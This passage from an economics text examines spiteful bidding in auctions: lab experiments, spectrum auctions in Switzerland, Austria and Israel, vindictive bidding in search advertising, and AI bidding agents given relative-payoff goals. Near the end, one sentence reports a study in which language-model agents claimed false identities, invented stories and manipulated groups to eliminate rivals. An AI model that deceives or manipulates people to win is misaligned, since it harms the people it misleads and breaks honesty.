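None of the four motives predicts every entry in the bottom row. Profit targeting doesn't either, because a buyer who wanted a profit margin would bid below her value in a second-price auction.

The sellers may still have felt spite despite the procurement result. Each person bid only once and knew little about her rivals' values, so she could not easily judge how far to lower her bid to hurt them. A stronger wish for profit could also have hidden a small amount of spite. But the result shows that people can misjudge a second-price auction by enough to outweigh any spite they feel. An experimenter who attributes all overbidding by buyers to spite may therefore be mistaking some misjudgment for spite.

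### How large α would have to be

If spite were a stable preference that explained most overbidding, the same spite weight should fit bids in different auctions, but the weights that fit the experiments vary widely. Each figure below except the first assumes that spite caused all the departure from selfish, risk-neutral behavior.

| Behavior | α needed |
|---|---|
| Zurich second-price auctions, extra overbidding against people | 0.07 |
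| Zurich second-price auctions, all overbidding against people | 0.13 |
| Andreoni and colleagues' first-price auctions, public values | under 0.1 |
| Andreoni and colleagues' first-price auctions, hidden values | 0.33 |
| Kirchkamp and Mill's all-pay auctions | 0.66 |
| Kirchkamp and Mill's first-price auctions | 1.45 |
| Mill and Stäbler's contest, American rule | 1.9 |

The first-price estimates are very sensitive to small differences in bids. With two bidders and evenly spread values, someone who bids a fraction k of her value appears to have α = (2k − 1)/(1 − k), so raising her bid from 60% to 75% of her value raises the estimate from 0.5 to 2. In Jena, bids rose by about 0.71 points for each extra point of value, which gives the 1.45 in the table.

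A spite weight (α) estimated from one auction predicts bids in another poorly. With α = 1.45, the Zurich participants would have overbid by almost 19 points on average, instead of the actual 5. With α = 0.07, first-price bidders in Jena would have bid only about 52% of their values. The higher estimates probably include the effects of risk aversion, regret, joy of winning or mistakes. The Zurich estimate of 0.07 comes closest to isolating spite because it is based on the comparison with computers.

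The allocation choices in Jena also suggest that the larger estimates of α are too high. In one choice, both people would receive 100 points unless the chooser gave up 15 of her own to take 30 from the other. Anyone with α above 0.5 should have done this, including a typical bidder with an α of 0.66, the value that best fitted the all-pay auctions. But 88% of the participants never gave up any points to hurt the other person. Losing an auction may provoke more spite than a calm choice between payments, but the bidding model uses the same α for both.

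## Spectrum and advertising auctions

Most people in these experiments bid against strangers for small sums. Telephone companies spend hundreds of millions on radio spectrum and compete for the same customers before and after the auction, so they have a commercial reason to care what a rival pays. Advertisers who bid for places next to search results may face the same few competitors every day. But outsiders who study these markets don't know what the spectrum or the advertising is worth to each bidder, so a regulator can only guess whether somebody has bid too much. Experimenters can tell because they set the values themselves.

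### The combinatorial clock auction

A spectrum auction sells many blocks of frequencies at once, and a company may need several of them together. In the older format, the simultaneous ascending auction, companies bid for each block separately. A company that needs four blocks can end up with two, at a price worth paying only if it had won all four. Janssen and Kasberger also note that companies that can guess the final division may settle on it early, at low prices. Many regulators therefore turned to the combinatorial clock auction, in which companies bid for whole packages. Ausubel and Baranov (2014) report that regulators had recently used it for more major spectrum auctions than any other format.

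It runs as follows:

1. In the clock rounds, the auctioneer announces a price for each kind of block, and each bidder names the package she wants at those prices. If bidders want more blocks of some kind than there are, that price goes up. The rounds end when demand no longer exceeds supply for any kind of block.
2. In the supplementary round, each bidder submits sealed bids for as many packages as the rules allow. She can also raise her earlier bids.
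3. The auctioneer takes all the bids from both stages and finds the combination with the highest total, accepting at most one bid from each bidder.
4. To set a winner's payment, the auctioneer works out how high the other bidders' total could have been without her and subtracts the total of their winning bids.

A last stage usually settles which exact frequencies each winner gets.

The payment rule extends the second-price auction to packages. With a single item, the others' total without the winner is the second-highest bid, and that is what she pays. With packages, her payment depends on how much her rivals bid for the blocks she won, so their losing bids set her price. Her own bids decide what she wins. (Real auctions often adjust the payments further, which the models below leave out.)

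Other rules limit the supplementary bids. If a bidder dropped some blocks when the price reached 9, she can't later add more than 9 per block to her bid to get them back. A similar limit applies to blocks beyond the package she bid for in the last clock round. If demand in that round exactly equals supply, the limits guarantee that every bidder wins the package she bid for in that round.

### A free way to raise a rival's price

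Suppose A and B are the only bidders for four identical blocks, and each additional block is worth the following to them, in millions:

| | First block | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 20 | 14 | 10 | 4 |

If both bid truthfully, A stops asking for a third block at a price of 8 and B stops at 10. The clock ends with two blocks each. B pays what A would have paid for B's two blocks, 8 + 4 = 12, and A pays what B would have paid for A's two, 10 + 4 = 14.

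Now suppose A asks for all four blocks until the price reaches 9, then drops to two. B still wants three, so the price rises to 10 and the clock again ends with two blocks each. Because A gave up her extra blocks only at 9, she may now bid up to 18 more for four blocks than for two. If she does, B pays 18 instead of 12, while A still gets two blocks and pays 14. Her bid for four blocks is 6 more than they are worth to her, but she knows it can't win.

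This works only because she inflated her demand during the clock rounds. If she had bid truthfully then, the limits would have held her to her true values. Inflating her demand is also fairly safe. If B had wanted only one block at 9, the clock would have stopped as soon as she dropped, with one block left over, and she could still have bid her true values in the supplementary round.

### What happens when everybody does this

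Raising B's price costs A nothing, so she needs only lexicographic spite to do it. Levin and Skrzypacz analysed this in 2016 using a model with two bidders sharing a divisible good. They found many equilibria when bidders are selfish, because once the clock rounds have determined who gets what, a bidder's remaining bids affect only her rival's payment, and she has no reason to prefer one bid to another. Her rival's bids in the clock rounds depend on which remaining bids he expects her to make. Levin and Skrzypacz conclude that the good is divided inefficiently when bidders use their remaining bids to hurt each other.

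The example suggests why. If A could bid up to the limit set by the final clock price, B would pay 20 for his two blocks, or 10 each. B would save money by asking for fewer blocks earlier and stopping the clock at a lower price. Regulators had hoped to avoid this behavior by dropping the older format. Janssen and Kasberger object that in one of Levin and Skrzypacz's models the bidders raise prices by more than the auction's limits allow.

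Janssen and Karamychev (2016) study the supplementary round in *Spiteful bidding and gaming in combinatorial clock auctions*. They take behavior in the clock rounds as given and show that truthful bidding is not an equilibrium if bidders also want to raise rivals' costs. Regulators introduced limits on bids to keep bidding consistent, but these limits also let each bidder work out which bids above her value are certain to lose.

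Janssen and Kasberger analyse both stages together and require bidders to follow the auction's rules. They first show that an efficient equilibrium cannot reveal the bidders' values during the clock rounds. If the clock rounds revealed that a bidder was strong, her rival would know how far he could safely raise her price, so a strong bidder does better to imitate a weaker one.

Efficient equilibria still exist if the bidders are not too uncertain about each other. In one such equilibrium, both bidders demand the entire supply until they suddenly switch to truthful demand, which stops the clock immediately. They then bid their true values for every division that might be efficient, so the spectrum is allocated efficiently. But the companies learn nothing about prices from the clock rounds, which were meant to help them do so.

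If the uncertainty is large, every equilibrium is inefficient. Some strong bidders hide their strength by asking for too little toward the end of the clock rounds, and the limits prevent them from bidding their full values later. A sealed auction with the same payment rule and no clock always has an efficient equilibrium, even when bidders are spiteful in this way. Janssen and Kasberger therefore attribute the inefficiency to the clock rounds.

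Ofcom, the British regulator, also discussed the danger of "risk-free bids" that drive up prices. After Britain's 2013 auction, the National Audit Office's *4G radio spectrum auction lessons learned* (2015) found that two operators, EE and Three, had made first-stage bids that they knew were unlikely to win. A company planning to raise a rival's price would have to inflate its demand in this way. But neither company bid like this in the final round, when it would have hurt a rival. The auditors thought the first-stage bids helped disguise what the companies wanted.

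### Switzerland, 2012

In February 2012, Switzerland sold almost all its mobile frequencies to its three operators in one combinatorial clock auction. ComCom and OFCOM's *Results of the auction of all mobile radio frequencies in Switzerland* (2012) gives the packages and prices. The last row gives the value of the winners' blocks at the official minimum prices. Two of these figures are approximate because the published results do not show who won a few blocks with different licence periods.

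| | Orange | Sunrise | Swisscom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 and 900 MHz bands | 30 MHz | 50 MHz | 50 MHz |
| 1800 MHz band | 50 MHz | 40 MHz | 60 MHz |
| 2.1 GHz band | 40 MHz | 20 MHz | 60 MHz |
| 2.6 GHz band | 40 MHz | 50 MHz | 85 MHz |
| Total | 160 MHz | 160 MHz | 255 MHz |
| Price paid, millions of francs | 154.7 | 481.7 | 359.8 |
| Minimum price, millions of francs | 154.2 | about 190 | about 260 |

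Sunrise paid 34% more than Swisscom for 95 MHz less spectrum. It paid about two and a half times the minimum price for its package, while Swisscom paid about 1.4 times the minimum and Orange paid almost exactly the minimum.

Sunrise (2012) called the auction a success and pointed out that it had won almost 40% of the valuable low frequencies, which reach further and penetrate buildings better. This helps explain why it paid more than Orange, but not why it paid more than Swisscom, which won just as much low-frequency spectrum. Swissinfo reported that all three operators said they were satisfied.

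Prices this uneven can arise without spite. In the example with four blocks, truthful bidding made A pay 14 and B pay 12 for identical packages, because B valued a third block more than A did. Swisscom, the market leader, may have valued extra spectrum more than its rivals did. Its truthful bids for larger packages would then have raised Sunrise's price, while Sunrise's lower bids for them would have kept Swisscom's price down. A tight budget would have the same effect. *Budget Constraints in Combinatorial Clock Auctions* notes that direct evidence of such constraints is difficult to find.

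The caps on how much each operator could buy also affected prices. No bidder could win more than 50 MHz in the two low bands together. Sunrise and Swisscom both reached that limit, so neither could also bid for Orange's low-frequency blocks, which helps explain Orange's low price. Both still had room to bid for some of Orange's spectrum in the 1800 MHz band, but Orange's price shows that they did not push it up noticeably, even if they were trying to raise other rivals' costs.

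### Austria, 2013

Three companies bid for 280 MHz of spectrum in Austria's 2013 auction. According to RTR's *Multiband Auction 800/900/1800 MHz (2013)*, A1 Telekom paid €1,030 million, T-Mobile €654 million and Hutchison €330 million, for a total of €2.01 billion.

The price was higher than RTR, the Austrian regulator, had expected. RTR's *Result of the 2013 multiband auction driven by consistently offensive bidding strategy* (2013) describes how it rose. After 72 clock rounds, the announced prices of all blocks added up to just over €2 billion. The bids made by then would have led to payments of only about €770 million, because losing bids set the payments. In the supplementary round, the companies submitted more than 4,000 bids, over 65% of them for the largest packages the rules allowed, each about half of the spectrum on sale. RTR said that such bids generally had little chance of winning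 and calculated that revenue would have been about €1 billion without them.

Truthful losing bids also raise prices, so the other billion does not measure spite. In the example with four blocks, A's truthful bids for three and four blocks make B pay 12. If the auctioneer ignored those bids, B would pay nothing.

RTR also said that the companies could have bid less aggressively and paid about half as much. The three together could have done so, but a company that held back alone would mainly have lowered its rivals' payments, and it needed them to hold back too to lower its own. In round 39, RTR began to reveal more about total demand, partly to give the bidders a chance to coordinate, and was surprised that they did not take it.

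The companies paid almost exactly the final clock prices, which Janssen and Kasberger see as a clear sign of aggressive bidding. If each extra block is worth less to a company than the last, truthful bids lead to payments below the clock price. In the example, the two bidders together pay 26 for blocks that cost 40 at the final clock price. In *Gaming in Combinatorial Clock Auctions*, Janssen and Karamychev also linked high prices in the Dutch and Austrian auctions to attempts to raise rivals' costs.

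A company might still have wanted a very large package for its own sake. A1 Telekom won half of the spectrum, the maximum allowed, so not all of its bids at that size were bluffs. RTR's *Multiband Auction 2013* (2014), the regulator's answer to the companies' complaints, explains that seven blocks in the 1800 MHz band let an operator run two generations of technology side by side. When blocks are worth more together, the later ones may be worth as much as the earlier ones, and payments under truthful bidding can then come close to the clock prices.

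Hutchison had also just taken over Orange's Austrian business, reducing the number of operators from four to three. Operators that expect less competition expect higher profits and will pay more for spectrum. RTR considered the merger a likely reason for the high revenue.

Some of the companies offered another explanation, that they were forced to bid too much in self-defence because two bidders could together buy all the spectrum and leave the third with none. RTR replied that bidding for a huge package is a poor defence. A company that wants to be sure of a small package should raise its bid for that package, and it could raise that bid without limit if it had asked for the same package in the last clock round. By round 58, all three had cut their demand enough to leave room for one another, so each could have protected itself this way.

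This reply also undermines RTR's argument that T-Mobile and Hutchison must have valued their spectrum at more than they paid, since they paid less than they had bid. A company that raises a bid for safety may bid more than the package is worth to it, because a higher bid doesn't directly raise its own payment. The winning bids therefore don't show what the spectrum was worth to the two companies.

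In the same document, RTR acknowledged that the companies may have bid for very large packages partly to raise their competitors' costs and improve their own relative position. It did not treat this as a reason to overturn the result. Two of the three companies had challenged the auction in court, and the Administrative Court upheld it in December 2014.

Unlike the Swiss operators, the Austrian operators paid similar rates, between 78 and 87 cents per MHz per resident by RTR's figures. If they were hurting one another, they were all doing it to a similar degree, but the rates would also be similar if all three simply valued large packages highly.

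### Israel, 2020

The most direct accusation of spiteful bidding concerns Israel's 5G auction in August 2020. On the evening of the results, the head of the operator Cellcom wrote on Twitter, "We chose not to hurt the others, and they chose to hurt us". Aradhye and colleagues, who quote him, report that Cellcom had objected during the auction and later told the Administrative Court that the rules allowed manipulation and spiteful bidding. The court rejected its appeal.

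Developing Telecoms' *Israel shares out 5G spectrum* lists licence fees of about $33.8 million for Cellcom, $26 million for Pelephone, and $18.3 million for Partner and HOT Mobile, which run a network together. Cellcom paid about 30% more than Pelephone and 85% more than Partner and HOT Mobile.

Aradhye and colleagues describe Cellcom's package as inferior to Pelephone's. But Telecompaper's *Israeli mobile operators acquire 5G spectrum in tender* (2020) reports that all three groups won the same amount of spectrum. Cellcom and Partner each listed 10 MHz in the 700 MHz band, 20 MHz in the 2600 MHz band and 100 MHz around 3500 MHz. The packages may have differed in quality or exact frequencies, but the quantities alone do not make Cellcom's inferior.

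Equal packages can cost different amounts even when everybody bids truthfully, as in the example with four blocks. The operators' shared networks complicate the comparison further. *Selling spectrum in the presence of shared networks* explains that most operators shared antennas and spectrum with other bidders, but each had to buy its own licences. A block's value to one operator could therefore depend on what its partner bought.

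The tweet is good evidence that Cellcom's management knew it could raise its rivals' payments, but weaker evidence about the rivals, since Cellcom had paid the most and had reason to blame somebody else. If Cellcom's account is right, the payment rule meant that its restraint saved its rivals money and brought Cellcom nothing in return.

### A cent below the rival

Search engines auction places for advertisements next to their results. In the generalized second-price auction, the highest bidder gets the top place, the next gets the second, and so on. Each advertiser pays only when somebody clicks, and the price per click is the bid of the advertiser just below. In *Vindictive Bidding in Keyword Auctions*, Zhou and Lukose (2006) call an advertiser "vindictive" if she raises the price a competitor pays without changing her own.

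In their example, a click is worth $1.00 to advertiser A and 50 cents to advertiser B, and a third advertiser bids 10 cents. The top place brings twice as many clicks as the second. Suppose A bids $1.00 and B bids 50 cents. B pays 10 cents a click. If B bid 99 cents instead, he would still pay 10 cents, but A's price would rise from 50 cents to 99 cents.

A can escape, however, by lowering her bid to 98 cents. She then drops to second place and pays 10 cents a click, while B pays 98 cents for clicks worth 50. B undercuts her in response, and they keep lowering their bids until A bids 56 cents and B bids 55. A then stays in the top place, because earning 45 cents a click there is as good as earning 90 cents on half as many clicks in second place.

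In a second-price auction for one item, a winner who finds the price too high can only give up the item. Here A can move down to second place instead, which limits how much B can hurt her. How much he has cost her depends on what he would otherwise have bid. Cary, Das and colleagues, in *Greedy Bidding Strategies for Keyword Auctions*, study a selfish rule called balanced bidding, in which an advertiser bids the price that would earn her the same profit one place higher. B would bid 30 cents under this rule, because a profit of 20 cents a click in the top place equals a profit of 40 cents a click on half as many clicks in second place. Compared with that bid, his vindictiveness costs A 25 cents a click.

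Zhou and Lukose prove that a stable set of bids always exists when there is a single pair of vindictive advertisers, but there may be none when three advertisers are all vindictive toward one another. Suppose a click is worth 30 cents to each of the three, a fourth advertiser bids 10 cents, and the second and third places bring 80% and 50% as many clicks as the first. Vindictive bids must be a cent apart, so if the lowest of the three is b, the others are b + 1 and b + 2.

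The middle advertiser pays b. She wants the top place, at a price of b + 2 cents, if b is below 20 cents. She wants the third place, at a price of 10 cents, if b is above 17.5 cents. At least one of these conditions holds for every b, so she always wants to move. There is therefore no equilibrium in pure strategies, in which nobody chooses bids at random, though one can exist with other values and click rates. Liang and Qi (2007) find that even one advertiser who keeps bidding a cent below a competitor can upset an equilibrium.

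### How often it happened

Zhou and Lukose looked for such bids in a public tool that showed what advertisers were bidding on Overture, Yahoo's advertising system. They compared neighbouring bids among the top seven for 55 search terms related to "inkjet". About 40% of the gaps were zero or one cent, although the average second price was $1.67.

So many tiny gaps are unlikely to be coincidence, but the higher bidder could have caused them as easily as the lower one. An advertiser who wants to appear above a competitor may bid a cent more. In a second-price auction she has no need to stay so close, but she may not realize this or may use software that sets her bid this way automatically. Zhou and Lukose had no record of how the bids changed over time, so they could not tell which bidder had changed their bid last.

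The paper's best evidence that some advertisers bid vindictively on purpose is that GoToast, a company that sold bidding software, offered a rule called Gap Jammer that corresponds to this strategy. The paper does not report how many customers used the rule.

Zhang and Feng (2011), in *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising*, model advertisers who keep adjusting their bids as their rivals do. This can produce bidding wars even when no advertiser wants to hurt a competitor, so bids that rise and fall in cycles would not prove spite either.

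### Draining a rival's budget

Many advertisers set a daily budget, and their advertisements disappear when it runs out. This gives a selfish competitor a reason to raise their costs. Suppose the top place in the example above brings 200 clicks a day and A's budget is $60. If B bids 30 cents, A's budget lasts all day, and B earns $40 from 100 clicks in second place. If B bids 55 cents, A's budget runs out after about 109 clicks. B then has the top place for the rest of the day at 10 cents a click, and his daily profit rises to about $58.

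Draining A's budget works only if she does not react. She earns about $49 a day if she stays on top, but in second place she could buy 100 clicks for $10 and earn $90. She could then bid a cent below B and make him pay more for each click than it is worth to him. The tactic is therefore most promising against an advertiser who rarely checks her bids or insists on being first.

Later ranking rules made vindictive bidding harder without eliminating it. In 2006, Google ranked advertisements by expected revenue, while Yahoo still ranked them by bid alone. When the ranking depends on each bid multiplied by a quality score, the lower advertiser's bid still affects what the advertiser above him pays. If his score is half hers, each extra cent he bids raises her price by half a cent. But to raise her price as far as possible without outranking her, he has to know both scores as well as her bid. If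 the scores vary from one search to the next, he will sometimes outrank her by accident and pay for the higher position.

First-price rules remove the opportunity to raise a rival's price with a losing bid, because the winner pays its own bid. Google's exchange for display advertising, which places advertisements on other companies' websites, moved to first-price auctions in 2019. The auctions for places beside search results kept the second-price principle, so the opportunity remains there in a weaker form.

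### Why the bids don't reveal the motive

B's attack on A's budget looks the same whether he wants her place or dislikes her. Spite and self-interest are also hard to tell apart in spectrum auctions. Janssen and Kasberger point out that a telephone company that pays too much for spectrum may get a worse credit rating and have to borrow at higher interest, which makes it a weaker competitor. A rival that expects this will drive up the price the company pays to increase its own future profit.

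RTR's reply to its critics casts some doubt on this motive. RTR argues that a licence fee is a sunk cost, which a company can't recover whatever it does next, so the fee should not affect what the company charges its customers. If so, making a rival overpay brings a commercial advantage only when the rival can't borrow freely. A commercial motive should then lead bidders to target rivals who are short of cash, whereas personal dislike need not depend on a rival's finances. A researcher could look for this pattern in full bidding records from many auctions, but would still have to allow for differences in what the spectrum was worth to each bidder.

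The motive may also arise within a company. Janssen and Kasberger suggest that owners may judge their bidding team by comparing its result with those of other companies, because nobody knows exactly what spectrum will earn over 15 years. The team then has a relative-payoff objective even if the owners care only about profit. Some advisers also consider relative results. NERA, a consultancy that has advised bidders in more than ten spectrum auctions, wrote a report for Telefónica UK on when tactical bidding can lead to better "absolute or relative outcomes".

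Even if a company admitted to spite, the admission would reveal little about how strong the spite was, because bidders in these auctions can often raise a rival's price at no cost to themselves, as they could in the Jena auctions with leaked bids. To measure the strength of the spite, an observer would have to find cases in which hurting the rival carried a real risk of winning unwanted spectrum, and know how much that spectrum was worth to the bidder.

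## AI agents rewarded for beating rivals

A bidding program's goal is easier to identify than a telephone company's motives, which outsiders have to guess, because somebody chose the program's goal. An owner may write it into an AI agent's instructions, for instance by telling it to finish the month ahead of the other sellers, or a developer may build it into the training. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a score for each and comes to favor those that score well. If the score is its own profit minus its rivals', the program has a relative-payoff objective.

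A developer can select for spite without intending to. Schaffer's argument about survival implies that this happens when she keeps whichever versions of an agent rank highest against one another, even if she trained every version for profit.

An owner who will face the same rivals again after the auction may also have commercial reasons to want a spiteful agent, but an owner who cares only about her profit in the auction itself does not. Bichler and colleagues analyse a market in which firms compete repeatedly and each firm sets how aggressively its agent bids. In the first-price auction, they find an equilibrium in which both owners choose a risk-seeking agent, which bids less than a risk-neutral one, whereas spite would raise bids. But an owner who compares her results with her rival's may still choose an aggressive agent, since it can finish ahead of a selfish one.

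### What the score measures

A developer can subtract a rival's profit from an agent's score only if she knows that profit. The organizer of a tournament or simulation knows what every item is worth to every agent. In a real auction, a developer may see who won and at what price, but not what the item was worth to the winner. She therefore has to score the agent on something else, and the substitutes lead to different bids.

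An AI agent that earns points when rivals pay a lot has the motive that Maasland and Onderstal studied. This motive lowers bids in a first-price auction. If the agent instead earns points for winning or for its position, its motive is closer to joy of winning, and it will bid high whatever the rival pays.

If only the final ranking counts, the best bid depends on the score so far. Suppose two agents have one second-price auction left, and A leads B by 3. A can lose almost 3 and still finish first, so it should bid at least 3 more than the item is worth to it. Under a relative-payoff objective, A's lead would not affect its best bid. A language model told to "outperform your competitors" has to choose among these objectives, because the instruction could mean any of them.

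Until 2019, Google offered a setting called Target Outranking Share, in which an advertiser named a competitor's website and chose how often her advertisement should appear above the competitor's. The system then adjusted her bids to reach that share. Gap Jammer, the GoToast rule described earlier, kept a bid just below a competitor's to make him pay more. Google's setting instead tried to place the advertiser above her competitor, where her bid no longer set his price. It could raise his costs only when it increased her bid but left it below his.

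### Agents that discover a rival's value

A spiteful bidder needs to know how high she can bid without winning, and software can learn this by trial and error in a repeated auction. Brandt and Weiß's antisocial agents did so in second-price auctions that offered the same item in every round. *An Antisocial Strategy for Scheduling Mechanisms* (Garg, Grosu and Chaudhary, 2005) adapted the method to computers that bid for jobs of different sizes. The lowest bidder gets the job and is paid the second-lowest bid, so a losing computer hurts the winner by bidding lower.

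Suppose a job costs machine A 10 and machine B 6. A first bids 10 and loses, and B is paid 10, for a profit of 4. A then lowers its bid by a fixed percentage, say 10%, on each new job, bidding 9, 8.1, 7.29, 6.56 and 5.90. The last bid wins, and A is paid 6 for work that costs it 10, but it learns from the payment what B bid.

From then on, A bids between 10 and 6, and closer to 6 the more weight it puts on B's losses. With a relative-payoff objective, it bids about 8, the price at which it does equally well on its own measure whether it wins or loses. A bid just above 6 would reduce B's profit further, but B could respond by asking for more than 6 and leave A with the job at a heavy loss.

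By that measure, the search doesn't leave A worse off. In the round A wins by accident, it loses 4, but B also doesn't make its usual profit of 4, so A is no further behind than if both had bid truthfully. In the other rounds, each of A's lower bids reduces B's profit without any loss to A.

A faster machine is faster by the same proportion on every job, so A can apply what it learned on one job to the next. The method fails if B's costs change unpredictably. It also achieves little if a third machine can do the job for 7, because B will then receive at most 7 whether or not A bids 8.

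### Tournaments with several items

Vetsikas and Jennings work out how agents should bid when a seller offers several identical items and each bidder wants only one. All winners pay the same price, which is either the lowest winning bid, as in a single-item first-price auction, or the highest losing bid, as in a single-item second-price auction.

For a tournament, they suggest that each agent maximize its own profit minus the average profit of its rivals. With N bidders, this means a spite weight of α = 1/(N − 1). With this weight, when values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and winners pay the lowest winning bid, their formula simplifies to N/(N + 1) of the bidder's value, however many items are for sale. The table shows the results for four bidders and two items.

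| | Winners pay lowest winning bid | Winners pay highest losing bid |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish bid | 2v/3 | v |
| Tournament bid | 4v/5 | (4v + 1)/5 |
| Each bidder's average profit, all selfish | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Each bidder's average profit, all in a tournament | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Vetsikas and Jennings also simulated auctions between agents with different spite weights. The tournament bidders always earned more than their opponents, so Vetsikas and Jennings conclude that aiming to beat the competition is more effective than pure self-interest. This is true only if "effective" means finishing ahead. In the right-hand column, a tournament bidder facing three truthful bidders earns 0.142 on average, and each truthful bidder earns 0.128. The tournament bidder would have earned 0.150 by bidding truthfully.

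Extreme spite did not guarantee first place. When all but one of the agents were very spiteful, the milder one earned much more than the others.

Vetsikas and Jennings attribute the high bids for scarce goods in the Trading Agent Competition partly to rivalry. These bids offer some evidence from software that other people wrote, but the entrants also needed the goods to make a profit, and nobody ran the same programs under a different scoring rule to separate the two explanations.

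### Learning from other firms' results

Software can also behave spitefully because of whose results it learns from. *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning* (Vriend, 2000) uses genetic algorithms, which keep a collection of rules, copy those that score well and vary the copies. In social learning, firms copy rules that did well for other firms, while in individual learning each firm compares only the rules it has tried or considered itself.

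In the earlier duopoly example, a firm that raised its output above the equilibrium level lost a little profit, but its rival lost more. A program that compares firms' profits will favor the increase, while one that compares a firm's own profits over time will reverse it. *Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning in the Cobweb Model* (Arifovic and Maschek, 2006) reports that Vriend found social learning led to the competitive outcome and individual learning to the Cournot equilibrium.

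Arifovic found in 1994 that both kinds of learning led to the competitive outcome. One possible source of such disagreements is how a firm scores rules it hasn't used. At a price of 4, a firm might estimate that an output of 5 would have earned 20, without accounting for how its own extra output would have lowered the price. A program with this flaw raises output as a spiteful one would, even though its calculation doesn't include other firms' profits.

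If an agent learns only from its own profit, every losing bid in a second-price auction earns the same score, zero, so training doesn't favor a losing bid of 2 over one of 7. If the score also subtracts the winner's profit, higher losing bids score better, and training should push the loser's bid up toward the winner's.

Truthful reporting can stop being the best strategy in a second-price auction when learning agents do the bidding, even if they care only about their own payoff. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies programs that learn to do about as well over time as the best fixed strategy would have done. In repeated second-price auctions, owners can gain by giving their agents a false value for the item. In first-price auctions, telling the agent the true value is a dominant strategy.

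No published experiment appears to train auction bidders on their own profit minus their rivals' and compare their bids with the spiteful equilibrium. The closest work concerns firms choosing quantities. *An individual evolutionary learning model meets Cournot* (2024) adds concern for other players' payoffs to a learning program and fits it to people's choices in a three-player market. The fitted program predicted how people would respond to a change in feedback, and new experiments confirmed the prediction with three and four players but not with two.

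### Language models as bidders

The most detailed study of language models in auctions is by Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*. They ran auctions among three copies of the same model, drew private values evenly between 0 and 49, and told every bidder to maximize its expected profit. They compared the bids with estimates of human behavior they reconstructed from published experiments.

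In the table, the average error is the average distance between the actual bid and the selfish equilibrium bid, as a percentage of the average equilibrium bid. For the models, the middle column does not count errors of 2% or less.

| | Average error, second-price | Second-price errors that were underbids | Average error, first-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.7% | about 8% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 81% | 27.6% |
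| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | about a third | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | all | 27.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% | 94% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | only one error | 0.1% |

If language models had picked up spite from human writing, they should overbid in second-price auctions as people do. Of the five models tested, only Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly overbid in these auctions. Gemini 2.0 Flash bid too high in first-price auctions and too low in second-price ones, whereas spite would raise bids in both. GPT-5-mini, the newest model and the only one that reasons at length before answering, made almost no errors.

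These results show how models bid when told to maximize profit, but not how the same models would bid if told to beat their rivals. No published auction experiment seems to have given language models that instruction. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) keeps the values and payment rules fixed in second-price and rising-price auctions and changes only the part of the prompt that explains the rules. A test of spite could use a similar design and change only the sentence that states the goal.

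Language models follow strategic instructions about rivals. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), a prompt instructed bidding agents to signal cooperation with low bids, match a rival's low bids and punish exploitation with high ones. Over ten-round runs, the agents lowered their bids until they reached the best joint outcome for the bidders. A prompt of similar length could instead instruct agents to work against their rivals.

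The 2025 survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* cites a study in which language-model agents claimed false identities, invented stories and manipulated groups to eliminate rivals. The study shows that such agents will harm a rival when that helps them win. A spiteful bidder goes further and gives up some of her own payoff to reduce a rival's.

### What to expect when such agents meet in auctions

The predictions below come from the theory in earlier sections. Experiments with people and simple software support them, but nobody seems to have tested them on modern AI agents.

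Rewarding agents for beating rivals will probably move money from their owners to whoever sells to them. In a second-price auction with uniformly distributed values, two bidders with a relative-payoff objective each keep a third of what selfish bidders would earn, and the seller collects the rest. This assumes that the seller isn't competing with the bidders. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) describes a market where the seller may be a competitor. Language-model agents bid in first-price auctions to carry out successive steps of a larger job, and the value of a step depends on what the next agent will bid for the result. If agents overbid, the money goes to the agent that did the previous step.

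The transfer would also stop if owners noticed what it cost them and went back to selfish agents. Owners who look only at rankings may not notice the loss, because two equally spiteful agents rank equally on average, as two selfish ones do.

Second-price auctions should be more exposed to spiteful bidding than first-price auctions, because they let a losing bidder raise the price the winner pays. The Jena experiment with leaked bids supports this prediction for people, and the argument about losing bids and training scores suggests that learning software will also discover this tactic. The prediction fails for an agent scored on how often it wins, because that agent will bid aggressively under either rule.

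It can also fail when several items are for sale. Suppose the three highest bidders each win an item and pay the lowest winning bid. The lowest winning bidder sets the price for all three, so each extra dollar she bids costs her one dollar and her rivals two in total. With α = 1 toward each rival, she gains by bidding above her value. For four such bidders with values uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, Vetsikas and Jennings's formulas give an average price of 0.60 under this rule. The price is 0.47 when winners pay the highest losing bid, and 0.20 under either rule when bidders are selfish. Vetsikas and Jennings expect this reversal whenever α is above 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of items. It doesn't arise under tournament scoring against the average rival, because α is then always below that threshold.

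When some bidding agents try to beat their rivals and others maximize profit, an item will probably sometimes go to a bidder who doesn't value it most, because a more spiteful agent bids more for an item of the same value. If every firm bought the same agent with the same goal, the highest-value bidder would win. Misallocation is therefore most likely while only some firms have adopted such agents, or where firms write their own instructions for them.

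Harming a rival should cost an agent less when agents can see each other's values or bids. In Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, people overbid more than twice as often when they knew that their partner valued the item more. Software agents can also search past auctions for patterns, as Garg and colleagues' machines do on a small scale, and two agents built on the same language model may be able to predict each other's bids. Hiding results and changing what is for sale between rounds would make rivals' values and bids harder to infer. But a lower cost doesn't always lead to more harm. In the second-price equilibrium, public values reduce the seller's revenue, because each bidder knows where to stop.

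A market operator who knows that agents are spiteful can design rules to profit from their spite. Chen and Micali's mechanism requires the seller to know a minimum spite weight, which is hard to establish for a person, but an AI agent's goal may be recorded in a settings menu. For example, an advertiser who used Target Outranking Share told the company running the auction which competitor she wanted to beat. The operator's ability to profit depends on bidders having no other market to use and on agents continuing to follow the goal when it becomes expensive. An owner can protect herself by forbidding her agent to bid more than the item is worth to her, or to pay anything when it wins nothing. An operator that wants to protect bidders can use rules such as Bartling and Netzer's bonus auction.

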